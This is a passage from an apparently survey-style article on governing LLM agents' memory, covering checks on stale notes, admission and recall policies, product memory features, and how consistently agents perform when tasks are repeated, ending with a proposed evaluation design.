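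For the payment to a friend's old number, GLOVE would detect the problem only after the money had gone, and repeating the payment to check would make things worse. For such actions, Yin and Du have a fallback in which GLOVE stops retrieving the suspect memory and waits for safer evidence from later events. In FrozenLake, the fallback delayed recovery from episode 26 to episode 32 after one change and from episode 45 to episode 54 after another. It prevents a second wrong payment, but preventing the first requires checking the memory before the agent pays.

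### A controller that abstains without checking

The controller in *An Interpretable Memory Decision Controller for LLM Agents Based on Three-Signal Complementarity* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also takes stakes into account, but it never checks the outside world. It combines a memory's relevance to the question, its reliability (how well the retrieved memories agree with each other) and the risk of the subject (medical and legal questions count as risky). From these signals it calculates a confidence *C* and a consistency α, which measures how far the combined signals point in the same direction as relevance alone. The final score, *C* × (0.3 + 0.7α), determines whether the controller uses the memories fully, uses them as a supplement, leaves them out or declines to answer.

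The researchers tested the controller on questions that invite common misconceptions, with both right and wrong answers in memory. The small model Gemma 4 E4B gave false answers 53.0 per cent of the time when it received all the memories and 23.3 per cent with the controller. With no memories the rate was 23.0 per cent, so the controller did no better overall than leaving memory out. On high-risk questions, it cut the false-answer rate to zero by declining to answer. With a stronger DeepSeek model, 87.7 per cent of all answers were refusals, both with the controller and when the model received every memory without it.

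Separating confidence from consistency adds little. The two have a correlation of 0.902, and average consistency was 0.950 for correct decisions and 0.946 for incorrect ones, a difference that changes the final score by about 0.3 per cent. The controller chose correctly between using and rejecting memories 61.2 per cent of the time. Any one signal alone scored 58.1 per cent, the same as always giving the more common answer. Zhang and colleagues stress that the controller needs no training and takes about 0.14 milliseconds. But agreement between memories can't reveal a silent change, because every record may be equally out of date. In the parcel example, a controller that can't check would have to choose between options with expected costs of 2.00 and 1.00, while checking would reduce the expected cost to 0.56.

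### Missing premises and wrong estimates

A gate can check only the premises it has listed, and how well it weighs them depends on the accuracy of its error estimates. Wang and colleagues tested both weaknesses, and the results limit what we can conclude from the 0 per cent figure.

The test on premises used 160 proposed actions of each of four kinds. With familiar tools, the gate found every critical premise and let no harmful actions through. With the three unfamiliar kinds, it still found most critical premises but let harmful actions through far more often.

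| Kind of action | Critical premises found | Harmful passes at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tools | 100.00 | 0.00 |
| New family of tools | 95.91 | 8.23 |
| New subject area | 92.45 | 15.19 |
| Unstructured language | 94.97 | 10.13 |

The hand-written rules account for the perfect score on familiar tools. Without them, the language model found 94.65 per cent of critical premises for those tools, and harmful passes rose to 10.76 per cent. For new tools and subject areas, the rules alone found only 12.58 per cent of critical premises. A developer who adds a tool would therefore need to write rules for it or accept a higher risk. StaleWorld's hand-written certificates were similarly limited to the tasks their designers had anticipated.

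The error estimates matter even more. They have to be calibrated, but this doesn't seem to take much data. When the gate used the recorded confidence without calibration, it triggered no checks and let harmful actions through in 65.83 per cent of cases, almost as many as with no gate. Fitting the estimates on a tenth of the training data reduced this to 3.40 per cent, and a quarter reduced it to zero. Letting every safe action through as well took half the data.

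However, that data came from the same kinds of artificial change as the test, and facts may change at quite different rates in deployment. In the parcel example, a gate that estimated the chance of a wrong address at 0.02 instead of the true 0.2 would check only when the possible loss was at least 12. It would send a parcel with a possible loss of 10 unchecked, at a true expected loss of 2.00. Song and Cai point out that a policy that checks only memories it rates as uncertain will never find errors in the rest.

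The gate also needs estimates of how reliable each check is and how large a loss each mistake would cause. In ToolSandbox, the researchers set the reliability of the checks and learned most of the losses from training cases. In real use, a developer may have to supply both. Wang and colleagues note that their simulators leave out damage to reputation and delayed effects, and they recommend human approval for irreversible actions.

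## Rules for what enters memory and what is recalled

AMV-GUARD checks an action just before the agent takes it. Other governance mechanisms act on the store, before the agent has proposed anything. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for comparing memory systems, separates retention policies, which decide what a system keeps, from recall policies, which decide what the agent sees. A recall policy can withhold a note without deleting it. Retention has received less attention. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), most memory systems extract facts by a fixed rule and don't treat writing to memory as a decision that needs governing.

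Suppose an agent notices that a software project's tests fail unless a local database is running, and the system stores this in a memory the project's agents share. Somebody later changes the tests, and another agent then recalls the note, which may now be out of date. The systems below intervene at different points in this sequence.

### Five reports that may be one

A system that counts reports can become too confident in a claim when the reports aren't independent. If five agents report that the tests need the database, one may have written it in a shared log and the other four copied it, or all five may have had the same misleading prompt.

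Suppose an agent makes such a report 60 per cent of the time when the claim is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, and that the claim starts with even odds. One report triples the odds, which makes the claim 75 per cent likely. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and make it 99.6 per cent likely, whereas five copies of one report leave it at 75 per cent.

*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) presents GovMem, a system that collects similar observations into one proposed memory and records where each came from. It groups observations that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, so that they don't count as separate evidence. It then looks for counterevidence and checks the memory's scope, such as which version of the project it applies to. Finally, it adds the memory to the store, rejects it or refers it to a person.

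In synthetic tests that included copied, outdated and out-of-scope claims, 59.7 per cent of the memories stored by counting reports should not have been there. GovMem reduced this false promotion rate to 4.0 per cent, but it stored only 96 per cent of the useful memories, while counting reports stored all of them. It also referred 15.1 per cent of proposals to a person. Counting distinct sources instead of reports did not help. It had a false promotion rate of 62.5 per cent and lost half of the useful memories. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they built these tests around the same signals GovMem uses.

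The downside was much greater on real records. People labelled 120 proposed memories from the researchers' own project and judged 67 of them safe to store. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Policy | Stored | Wrongly stored | Useful memories stored | Referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check source and scope | 105 | 39 | 66 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 72 | 7 | 65 | 45 |
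| Refer everything not independent | 61 | 2 | 59 | 59 |
| GovMem | 31 | 1 | 30 | 83 |

GovMem stored fewer than half of the useful memories. The other 37 were awaiting human review, and agents have to rediscover those facts until it happens. A much simpler rule, which refers a claim to a person whenever its reports are not independent, stored almost twice as many useful memories with one more error and fewer referrals. Qi and colleagues accept that GovMem does not beat this rule. GovMem's low error rate is also uncertain because it rests on a single mistake, which is one in 31 overall but one in nine among the proposals held back from development.

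GovMem's approach failed on records from two public programming agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Reviewers examined 133 proposals, including all 11 that had passed a verification step, and found none safe to store automatically. The evidence that seemed to verify a proposal was often routine output from a testing tool. In the database example, a message that all tests passed would show that the tests ran, but not that they needed the database. The researchers chose these 133 proposals because they were important or doubtful, so the result is not a typical failure rate. They have prepared an experiment to test whether wrongly stored memories harm later work, but have not run it.

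Stricter admission rules can exclude useful memories even when the checker is good. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that rejecting a supported memory removes information the agent could have used, and studies whether more detailed checks make valid memories harder to keep. They could, because each additional check is another chance to reject a true claim. If a checker approves each part of a true claim 95 per cent of the time, independently, and every part must pass, it approves a five-part claim only 77 per cent of the time.

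### Marking notes that depend on an outdated one

Suppose the database claim enters the store and other notes build on it. A developer then rewrites the tests to use a simulated database and tells an agent. The notes built on the old claim may now be wrong too, so replacing that claim alone is not enough. CUPMEM predicts which other areas of a user's life a change could affect, while *PACMI* follows recorded links between notes.

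A "supports" link runs from a note to a conclusion drawn from it, and a "used-by" link runs from a conclusion to a decision that relied on it. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges which notes the evidence directly updates or contradicts. Ordinary code then follows the links from those notes and gives every note it reaches one of four validity states.

| State | Example after the tests change | Ranking adjustment, current questions | Ranking adjustment, questions about the past |
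|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The live site uses this database | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Needs verification | New developers must install the database | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| Historical only | The set-up script should start the database first | −0.10 | +0.12 |
| Superseded | The tests need a local database | −0.22 | +0.12 |

The old claim supported the note about new developers, so that note now needs verification. The decision about the set-up script used that note, so the decision becomes historical only. The note about the live site stays active because no link connects it to the old claim. A system that went by similarity might have demoted it because it is about the same database. If several paths lead to one note, it takes the state furthest down the table.

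PACMI adds the adjustment to a score based mainly on similarity, so outdated notes can still reach the prompt. For questions about the present, 34 per cent of the entries it retrieved were outdated or affected by the change. PACMI relies on a further step, in which a model checks whether the question assumes a superseded fact. If so, the software puts both the old and new facts in the prompt. *CALM* (2026) describes a stricter design, with hard limits on which retrieved memories can enter the prompt.

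The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each. It answered 99 per cent correctly, compared with 90 per cent for the best alternative, which links related notes but does not track whether they are valid. The whole gap came from questions that assumed an outdated fact, the kind most models failed in the STALE benchmark. The check on the question helped most. Without it, errors on those 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. Without following links, errors over all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

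The links had little chance to help in this benchmark because each case had only six old notes and the system retrieved five entries per question, so the model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. The links might help more in a larger store. However, the researchers supplied the links between the old notes, while a deployed system would have to infer them and would sometimes get them wrong.

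The benchmark also could not measure how often PACMI demotes a valid note, because the change affected every linked note. In the example, new developers may still need the database to run the live site's code. If so, PACMI would have wrongly demoted the set-up decision, and demoted it further than the unverified note it depends on.

The experiment is good evidence for keeping old records. When a language model overwrote notes, the system correctly answered only 42 of 100 questions about the past, while PACMI answered all 100 correctly.

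### Competing for space in the prompt

Even a well-kept store usually holds more than fits in a prompt. In MemArchitect, described by Kumar, Ba and Pan (2026), in *MemArchitect*, stored items compete for that space. Each gets the score

similarity × *R*^λ × (1 + β*U*),

where *R* measures how fresh the item is and *U* how useful it has been. The weights λ and β depend on the question. For a plain factual question λ is 0, so age doesn't matter, and for a reasoning question it is 1. A second model discards items that have little to do with the question, and the highest scorers fill the available space.

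An item's freshness *R* falls with the time *t* since it was last used: *R* = 1/(1 + (19/9)(*t*/*S*)), where *S* is the item's stability. Suppose the database note has a stability of 30 days. If no agent uses it, *R* falls below 0.7 after about six days, and a background process may compress the note. After about 33 days, *R* falls below 0.3 and the process may delete it. This clean-up runs only when the stored text has become repetitive.

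Using a note raises both its stability and its *U*. MemArchitect counts a note as used when it finds the note's words in the agent's answer, which doesn't show whether the note was true. Each use moves *U* about 60 per cent of the way towards 1, so two uses raise it from 0.5 to 0.92. For questions that combine several facts, where β is 1.5, that increases the note's score by 36 per cent. An outdated note that agents keep following could therefore rise in the ranking, although Kumar and colleagues did not test this.

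The paper's abstract says that governed memory outperforms raw memory, but the experiments don't test a raw memory store. They compare MemArchitect with two other managed systems: SimpleMem, which compresses conversations, and MemOS, which manages memory much as an operating system does. The table gives the percentage of questions about long conversations that were answered correctly.

| Question | SimpleMem, Qwen2.5-3B | MemArchitect, Qwen2.5-3B | MemOS, Llama-3.1-8B | MemArchitect, Llama-3.1-8B |
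|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 79.4 | 95.0 | 74.0 | 53.2 |
| Several facts | 66.7 | 95.8 | 36.0 | 40.1 |
| Dates and order | 56.1 | 95.3 | 72.0 | 27.1 |
| Open domain | 67.1 | 93.1 | 45.0 | 56.3 |

The average gain of 7.45 points that Kumar and colleagues report combines the two experiments. MemArchitect averaged 27.5 points more than SimpleMem in one and 12.6 points less than MemOS in the other. Kumar and colleagues attribute the collapse on dates to the forgetting rule, which deletes facts that come up only once, and argue that developers can tune it. Oddly, MemArchitect did much better with the smaller model. Each model graded its own answers, so the 3-billion-parameter model may have been a lenient judge.

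Two of MemArchitect's policies were still only planned: one for resolving contradictions between notes, and one for deleting every summary derived from a note the user has removed. Its results are therefore little evidence of how it would handle outdated facts, the problem that motivated it.

### What deployed products do with old memories

The makers of deployed products describe simpler rules.

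| Product | Outdated items | Review | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, project facts | Checks cited code before use; deletes facts unused for 28 days | Repository owners can read the stored facts | Owners delete facts by hand |
| Claude Code, automatic notes | Stamps many notes with the time of writing | Users can open every file | Files stay until the user or Claude edits or deletes them |
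| ChatGPT | Revises memories in the background as time passes | Users see a summary that may omit details | Users must remove the information from each place that holds it |

GitHub lets Copilot save facts even from code changes that were never merged, and relies on the later check to catch those that don't apply. It considered a background service to resolve conflicts and remove stale facts, but rejected it as complex and expensive, particularly since agents would still have to reconcile notes with the current code. In a test where an unusually large share of memories came from abandoned work, memory still raised the precision of Copilot's code reviews by 3 per cent and their recall by 4 per cent.

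Copilot's notes on a user's preferences are harder to check because no line of code can confirm them, and GitHub says Copilot uses its "best judgment" for them. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026), when a user asks Copilot to forget something, it directs them to the right settings page and votes the memory down where it can. Switching memory off for a project stops Copilot from reading and storing project facts but doesn't delete existing ones.

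Claude Code has a stricter rule on entry. Anthropic says Claude doesn't save what it can work out from the code, such as file locations, which keeps out many facts that would go stale with the next edit. Users can still ask it to remember such a fact, and Anthropic gives the example that a project's tests need a local Redis database. When the index of notes nears its size limit, the software reminds Claude to merge or drop stale entries. Users can also ask for an audit of their own instruction files for contradictions and references to files that no longer exist.

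OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledges that ChatGPT's older saved memories tended to go stale. The newer system can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over, without the user telling it to. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that to remove a fact completely, users need to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any copies in the memory summary, files or connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" deletes none of these. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

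### A change that nobody reports

Now suppose the developer rewrites the tests without telling any agent. GovMem correctly approved the claim earlier, when it was true. PACMI receives no new evidence, so the claim stays active and keeps its 0.12 bonus. MemArchitect may lower the note's rank with age but will raise it again if agents keep using the note. ChatGPT's method works for a trip with an end date, but the database claim has no end date.

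Copilot could catch the change without anyone reporting it, because it rereads the cited code each time before using the note. But if the developer made the change in a file that the note doesn't cite, this check could miss it too.

*RegimeCouncil* (2026) describes the same gap in most existing systems, which resolve a conflict once a correction arrives, even though facts in deployed assistants often go stale silently. None of the experiments on GovMem, PACMI and MemArchitect included a silent change. The closest evidence comes from StaleWorld. When Ren and Zhang removed the live checks from their memory system, success right after the change collapsed, even though the system still normally saved only successful results. Being selective about what was saved did not protect the agent, because the notes had been correct when they were saved.

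Defenders of such rules can reply that the rules prevent a different kind of error. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that a store that only grows accumulates "duplicates, stale advice, overgeneralized lessons, and contradictions", which spoil retrieval. Results from Xiong, Lin and colleagues support this, since the driving agent they tested did worse when it saved all its work and better when it saved only correct work. A check before an action can confirm a phone number, but there may be nothing to look up when the stored item is a poor method or too broad a lesson. Keeping such items out of the store is probably the better defence.

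The defenders also say that the rules add little overhead, which is true of some rules. In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), a typical write took 11 milliseconds, of which the two governance components used 0.044 milliseconds. But those components control whether a process may write and whether the write reached every store. Judging whether a claim is true or still valid takes more work. PACMI needed 400 extra model calls in its benchmark, compared with 100 for the best alternative, and GovMem referred 69 per cent of the real proposals to people.

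Rules for the store could also make checks more useful. A failed check is new evidence, so PACMI could follow the links from the failed note and mark everything that depends on it. One lookup would then correct several notes. An agent that can make only a few checks must still choose which sources to open, so links to sources are not enough by themselves. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) found that models with few checks available often relied on an outdated constraint instead of rechecking it, but that targeted rules for selecting memories could restore accurate decisions. The papers on GovMem and PACMI do not test such a combination.

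The studies of GovMem, PACMI and MemArchitect also didn't measure variance across repeated runs. The PACMI study ran each method once, with deliberate randomness switched off, and Kumar and colleagues give a single score for each type of question. The GovMem and PACMI papers do report confidence intervals, calculated by resampling the same results. These intervals estimate how much a score depends on the choice of cases. They can't show whether GovMem would store the same claim, or PACMI would give the same answer, if the same case were run again.

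## How much agents vary when a task is repeated

Researchers have to give an agent the same task several times, without changing anything, to find out whether it would act the same way twice. Most such studies measure how consistent agents are in general, using agents that keep no notes between sessions, so their results apply only indirectly to agents with stale notes.

### Same tools, different arguments

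In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as emailing a contact or finding a free hour in a calendar. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so differences between runs came from the models. The six models, all old by now, were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a smaller version of each, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B.

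Tool-sequence similarity compares the order of the tools in two runs. It equals 1 − *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, and *n* is the length of the longer sequence. Argument consistency compares the arguments, or inputs, of the two calls at each position. It is the number of arguments the two calls share divided by the number of distinct arguments across both, averaged over positions.

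One task is to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting has moved. Suppose that in two runs the agent looks up Alice and sends the same message to the same address, but with different subject lines. The tool sequences match, so their similarity is 1. The lookups have identical arguments and score 1. The emails have four distinct arguments between them (the address, the message and two subject lines) and share two, so they score 0.5. Argument consistency is the average, 0.75.

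Now suppose the agent skips the lookup in the second run because it has an address in a note. The two sequences differ by one deletion and the longer one has two calls, so similarity falls to 0.5. Argument consistency falls to 0 because the first call is a lookup in one run and an email in the other. A low argument score can therefore come from a skipped step as well as from different wording.

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. Of the pairs of runs that diverged, 60 per cent did so within the first two steps. Even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so such early divergence is not very surprising.

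When a model's tool sequences for a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2 per cent of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2 per cent when similarity was lower. Part of this link comes from Yagubyan's marking scheme, which counts a run as correct only if the agent calls every required tool. Leaving out a required tool in some runs therefore lowers both similarity and correctness.

Argument consistency had no clear link with correctness, probably because most differences were harmless, such as the wording of a search. A difference would matter in the payment to a friend's old phone number, because an agent can call the same tools in the same order and still pay a stranger if it enters the wrong recipient account.

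### Disagreement as a warning of failure

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from different texts. The agents could search, open a text or answer. Over the ten runs of a question, they took an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. Models were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, compared with 41 to 65 per cent where they used four or more.

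Hard questions can cause both disagreement and errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and about zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Disagreement may still help identify answers to distrust, whatever its cause. Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 74–82 per cent to 87–88 per cent for three of the models, but left 38–46 per cent of questions unanswered. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point.

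This filter can't catch errors that an agent makes every time. A model used at most two sequences and its most common answer was wrong on 5.5 to 10 per cent of questions. These cases made up 61 per cent of Claude's errors, although some were correct answers that the automatic marking rejected. Stale notes would probably add to these errors.

Mehta also lowered the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, from 0.7 to 0 on 20 questions. Gemini's average number of action sequences fell from 2.2 to 1.0 and Claude's from 1.7 to 1.0, so both models became fully repeatable in their actions. Gemini's accuracy stayed at 75 per cent and Claude's at 85 per cent.

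### Results, actions and cost

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure three kinds of variation separately:

- Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run ends the same way, 0.36 if four runs in five succeed and 0 if half do.
- Trajectory consistency has two parts, one for how often the agent uses each type of action and one for the order of its actions.
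- Resource consistency is *e*^(−*v*), where *v* is the standard deviation of cost, time or calls divided by their mean, averaged over these resources. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

The researchers ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all models, even with the temperature set to 0 wherever possible. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Their use of tokens and computing also varied widely, especially on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

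A design change can reduce one kind of variation between runs while increasing another. *I-PTC* (2026) compares ordinary tool calls with a method in which the model writes programs that call the tools, using three runs of 240 tasks. With GPT 5.4, the new method raised the standard deviation of accuracy from 0.2 to 2.5 points but lowered that of tokens per task from 1,600 to 700. With Claude Opus 4.7, both fell, from 7.1 to 1.5 points and from 26,900 to 2,500 tokens. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but an evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed the drop in token variation for both models.

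### The chance of succeeding every time

Someone who relies on an agent every day often needs to know pass^*k*, the chance that *k* runs of the same task all succeed. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of them does. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) estimate pass^*k* from *n* runs with *c* successes by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successful runs by the number of ways to choose *k* of all *n* runs. If five of six runs succeed, 5 of the 15 ways to choose four runs include only successes, so pass^4 is one third, while pass@4 is 1.

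Even without tools, the best current models are not perfectly consistent. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models simple questions about pictures, counting and logic, each in four similar versions. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single attempt. On average, they got all four versions right four times each for only 85.8 per cent of the questions. The researchers had picked questions that earlier models sometimes failed, so models may do better on everyday questions.

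The drop is larger with tools and longer tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) ran agents eight times on each of 45 auditing tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69.2 per cent of single attempts, but passed all eight on only 44.4 per cent of tasks. For Claude Fable 5.1, the figures were 65.8 and 31.1 per cent. If Opus 5.5 had had the same 69.2 per cent chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5 per cent of them, so it was quite dependable on many tasks and less so on others.

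The table adds results from two more benchmarks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran each model five times on 100 difficult programming tasks. For these tasks, "solved" means full marks. The analysis tasks are one group of 48 from *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), with three attempts at each.

| Tasks | Model | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (100) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
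| Programming (100) | GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |
| Programming (100) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 |
| Analysis (48) | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 17 |
| Analysis (48) | Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Analysis (48) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | 16 |

Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a success in programming but nearly always did in analysis, so consistency depends on the tasks as well as the model. The consistency in analysis includes failures, since the model failed 30 of the 48 tasks on all three attempts.

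As with the StaleWorld averages, a model's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. In the programming tests, Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score of the seven models, with a margin of 0.4 points for run-to-run variation. Yet its scores on a single task had the highest average standard deviation, 16.9 points, compared with 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra. The number of steps in a run was only weakly correlated with its score, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.17 for every model.

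Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied a single task in more depth in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and each of six combinations of agent and open model made 52 attempts. The typical standard deviation within a combination (0.0107 on the accuracy measure) was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages (0.0095). When two combinations were compared on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28 to 44 per cent of the time.

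### When lower variance means more failure

Suppose an agent with a stale note repeats the same task many times. It reuses the note in half its runs and checks it in the rest, succeeding 10 per cent of the time when it reuses the note and 80 per cent when it checks. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any such agent.

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With a success rate of *p*, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*). The agent succeeds in 45 per cent of all runs, so its variance is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. This total has two parts:

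- Variation within each behaviour is 0.09 when the agent reuses the note and 0.16 when it checks, which averages 0.125.
- Variation from switching between the two is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.1)², or 0.1225.

A gate that always required the check would remove the 0.1225, and so would making the agent reuse the note every time. The table compares the three policies, assuming runs are independent.

| Policy | Success rate | Variance of results | Outcome consistency | Chance of four successes in four runs |
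|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reuse | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.0001 |
| Switch between the two | 0.45 | 0.2475 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Always check | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The agent that always reuses the note has the lowest variance and the highest outcome consistency because it is consistently wrong. Checking ranks first only on success rate and pass^4. A gate that improves the success rate can also raise the variance. An agent that checks in one run out of ten succeeds 17 per cent of the time, with a variance of 0.141. Making it always check raises the success rate to 80 per cent and the variance to 0.16.

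Cost, by contrast, is the same in every run under either fixed policy, leaving out the loss from acting on the stale note. With the prices from the first section, reusing the note costs 1 unit, while a check that fails costs 2 and re-solving the task another 10. The switching agent thus spends either 1 or 12 units, with a standard deviation of 5.5. A gate could therefore make tool calls and spending fully predictable while one run in five still failed.

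In real experiments, an agent's results can vary widely when it repeats the same task. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, reports that this variance averaged 0.125, out of a possible 0.25, for the two leading agents, which run on GPT and Claude. The agents' own choices account for only part of it, because random noise in the task's data also changed between attempts. Splitting this variance as above would require a record of which runs included a check.

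### How much of the argument rests on measurements

An agent can carry out a step in one run of a task and leave it out in another. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests 12 models on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, with three runs per task. In 30.6 per cent of the combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. Where a failed run left out a required step, the same model carried out that step in at least one of its other two runs in 44 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In Yin's experiment with doors and keys, agents also made checks in some runs but not in others, though those checks were unnecessary.

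Agents may switch in the same way between checking a stale note and reusing it, but this is an inference and may not be true of every agent. In StaleWorld, the agent with unchecked notes submitted its old answer every time, so there was no switching for a gate to remove. The gate's benefit, which Ren and Zhang measured, was a higher success rate after the change.

Switching should matter more when a task depends on several notes. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) do a similar calculation for an agent that has to open four stored procedures. If it opens each with an independent probability of 0.6, it opens all four in only 13 per cent of runs. They plan 20,400 trials to measure the real probabilities. A gate that required every check would raise the 13 per cent to 100, provided the gate itself is consistent. AMV-GUARD might not be consistent, because its language model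 could propose different facts to check in different runs.

Some evidence suggests that changes outside the model can make results steadier. In Yin and Du's FrozenLake game, correcting outdated memories produced the same success rate after the first change in all ten runs. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) compares a programming agent that has only a command line with one that has similar abilities through a different set of tools. With 30 runs per task, the different tool set raised pass^5 by 0.067 for Qwen3Coder-30B, while average performance stayed in a similar range. Neither experiment tested a gate that orders checks.

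### A controller that fixes the order of steps

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a governance mechanism reduces variation. Two small open models calculated expected losses on loans and classified clauses in a contract, 100 times under each condition. A controller fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool at each step, validated the output and limited retries. A second version of the controller also made the model write a plan in a set format and blocked all tool calls until the plan passed. The table shows the share of runs whose complete record matched the most common one.

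| Task and model | No controller | Controller | Controller with plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

Of the four cases, the first controller made the records more alike in one and less alike in two, and the small gain in the fourth could be due to chance. Dhage traced the differences to the wording of the plans, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. Even without a controller, the tools, their order and the final outputs were almost identical.

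Much of the apparent improvement to 1.00 with the plan check must come from a change in what the software records. Once a plan passes, the software logs a standard version instead of the model's own words, so differences in wording disappear from the record. Success rates were between 97 and 100 per cent under all conditions, so the controller had little variation in results to remove.

The effect on token use and time was easier to see. With the plan check, the agents used 15 to 17 per cent fewer tokens than with no controller. Qwen's median time fell by 14 to 25 per cent, while Gemma's rose by 41 to 47 per cent, possibly because more of its plans failed the check and it had to rewrite them.

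Both tasks had a single correct order of steps that the developer could write down in advance. An agent with old notes has such a fixed order only if it checks every note every time, which wastes effort when little is at stake, as the parcel example showed. A selective gate would have to reach the same decision in each run from its own estimates of risk, and Dhage's experiment did not test that.

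## An evaluation that would show whether governance helps

Ren and Zhang found that checking every note protects an agent from silent changes, and Wang and colleagues found in the AMV-GUARD study that a gate can save some of those checks. Neither study measured how much results vary when an agent repeats the same task, or compared its mechanism with the same number of random checks. The experiment proposed here would do both. Nobody has run it, though most of its parts come from published studies.

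### Tasks and worlds

The experiment uses 100 tasks like those in StaleWorld, such as paying the owner of a phone number. Each task comes with a note that was true when the agent saved it. Every run starts from the same copy of the apps and the memory, so earlier runs can't affect later ones. In StaleWorld, notes carried over between episodes, and later results depended partly on what the agent had happened to save.

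The agent attempts each task in three worlds. In the first, nothing has changed since it saved the note. In the second, a change the agent wasn't told about has made the note stale, for example because the saved number now belongs to someone else. In the third, only irrelevant facts have changed, such as other people's numbers. The third world tests whether a mechanism treats a note as stale whenever anything nearby changes.

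The designers have to work out the correct result separately for every world. Ren and Zhang did this for 1,356 worlds with irrelevant edits and found that none of the answers had changed. But when they combined irrelevant and relevant edits, the edits interacted in 40 of 678 tasks and changed the details of the correct action.

Until the agent checks, it can't distinguish a silent change from no change. If every note were equally likely to be stale and every task had the same stakes, even a perfect gate would have no basis for checking one note before another. The experiment therefore varies the note's age and the size of the possible loss, both visible to the gate. Half the notes are 10 days old and half are 200 days old. At the earlier rate of one change in a thousand per day, about 1 per cent of the newer notes and 18 per cent of the older ones would be stale. In each group, a mistake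 loses 10 units in half the tasks and 100 in the other half. Every task still runs in all three worlds, and the analysis weights the results by these chances of staleness.

### Five policies and a random control

The agent attempts every task under five policies:

- always reuse;
- always check, and re-solve if the check fails;
- always re-solve, without a note;
- let the model choose, with the note and all the tools;
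- let a gate such as AMV-GUARD decide.

A sixth condition, the random control, makes as many checks as the gate but on randomly chosen runs. Without it, a gate could seem to choose well when to check, when it only checks more often than the model does. The table shows the expected results for a perfect gate, assuming that checks and re-solving never fail. Its cost figures use the units from the first section (1 for reuse, 2 for a check and 10 for re-solving) and include losses from mistakes.

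| Policy | Checks per 100 runs | Stale actions per 100 runs | Expected cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reuse | 0 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Random control | 25 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Perfect gate | 25 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Always check | 100 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Always re-solve | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

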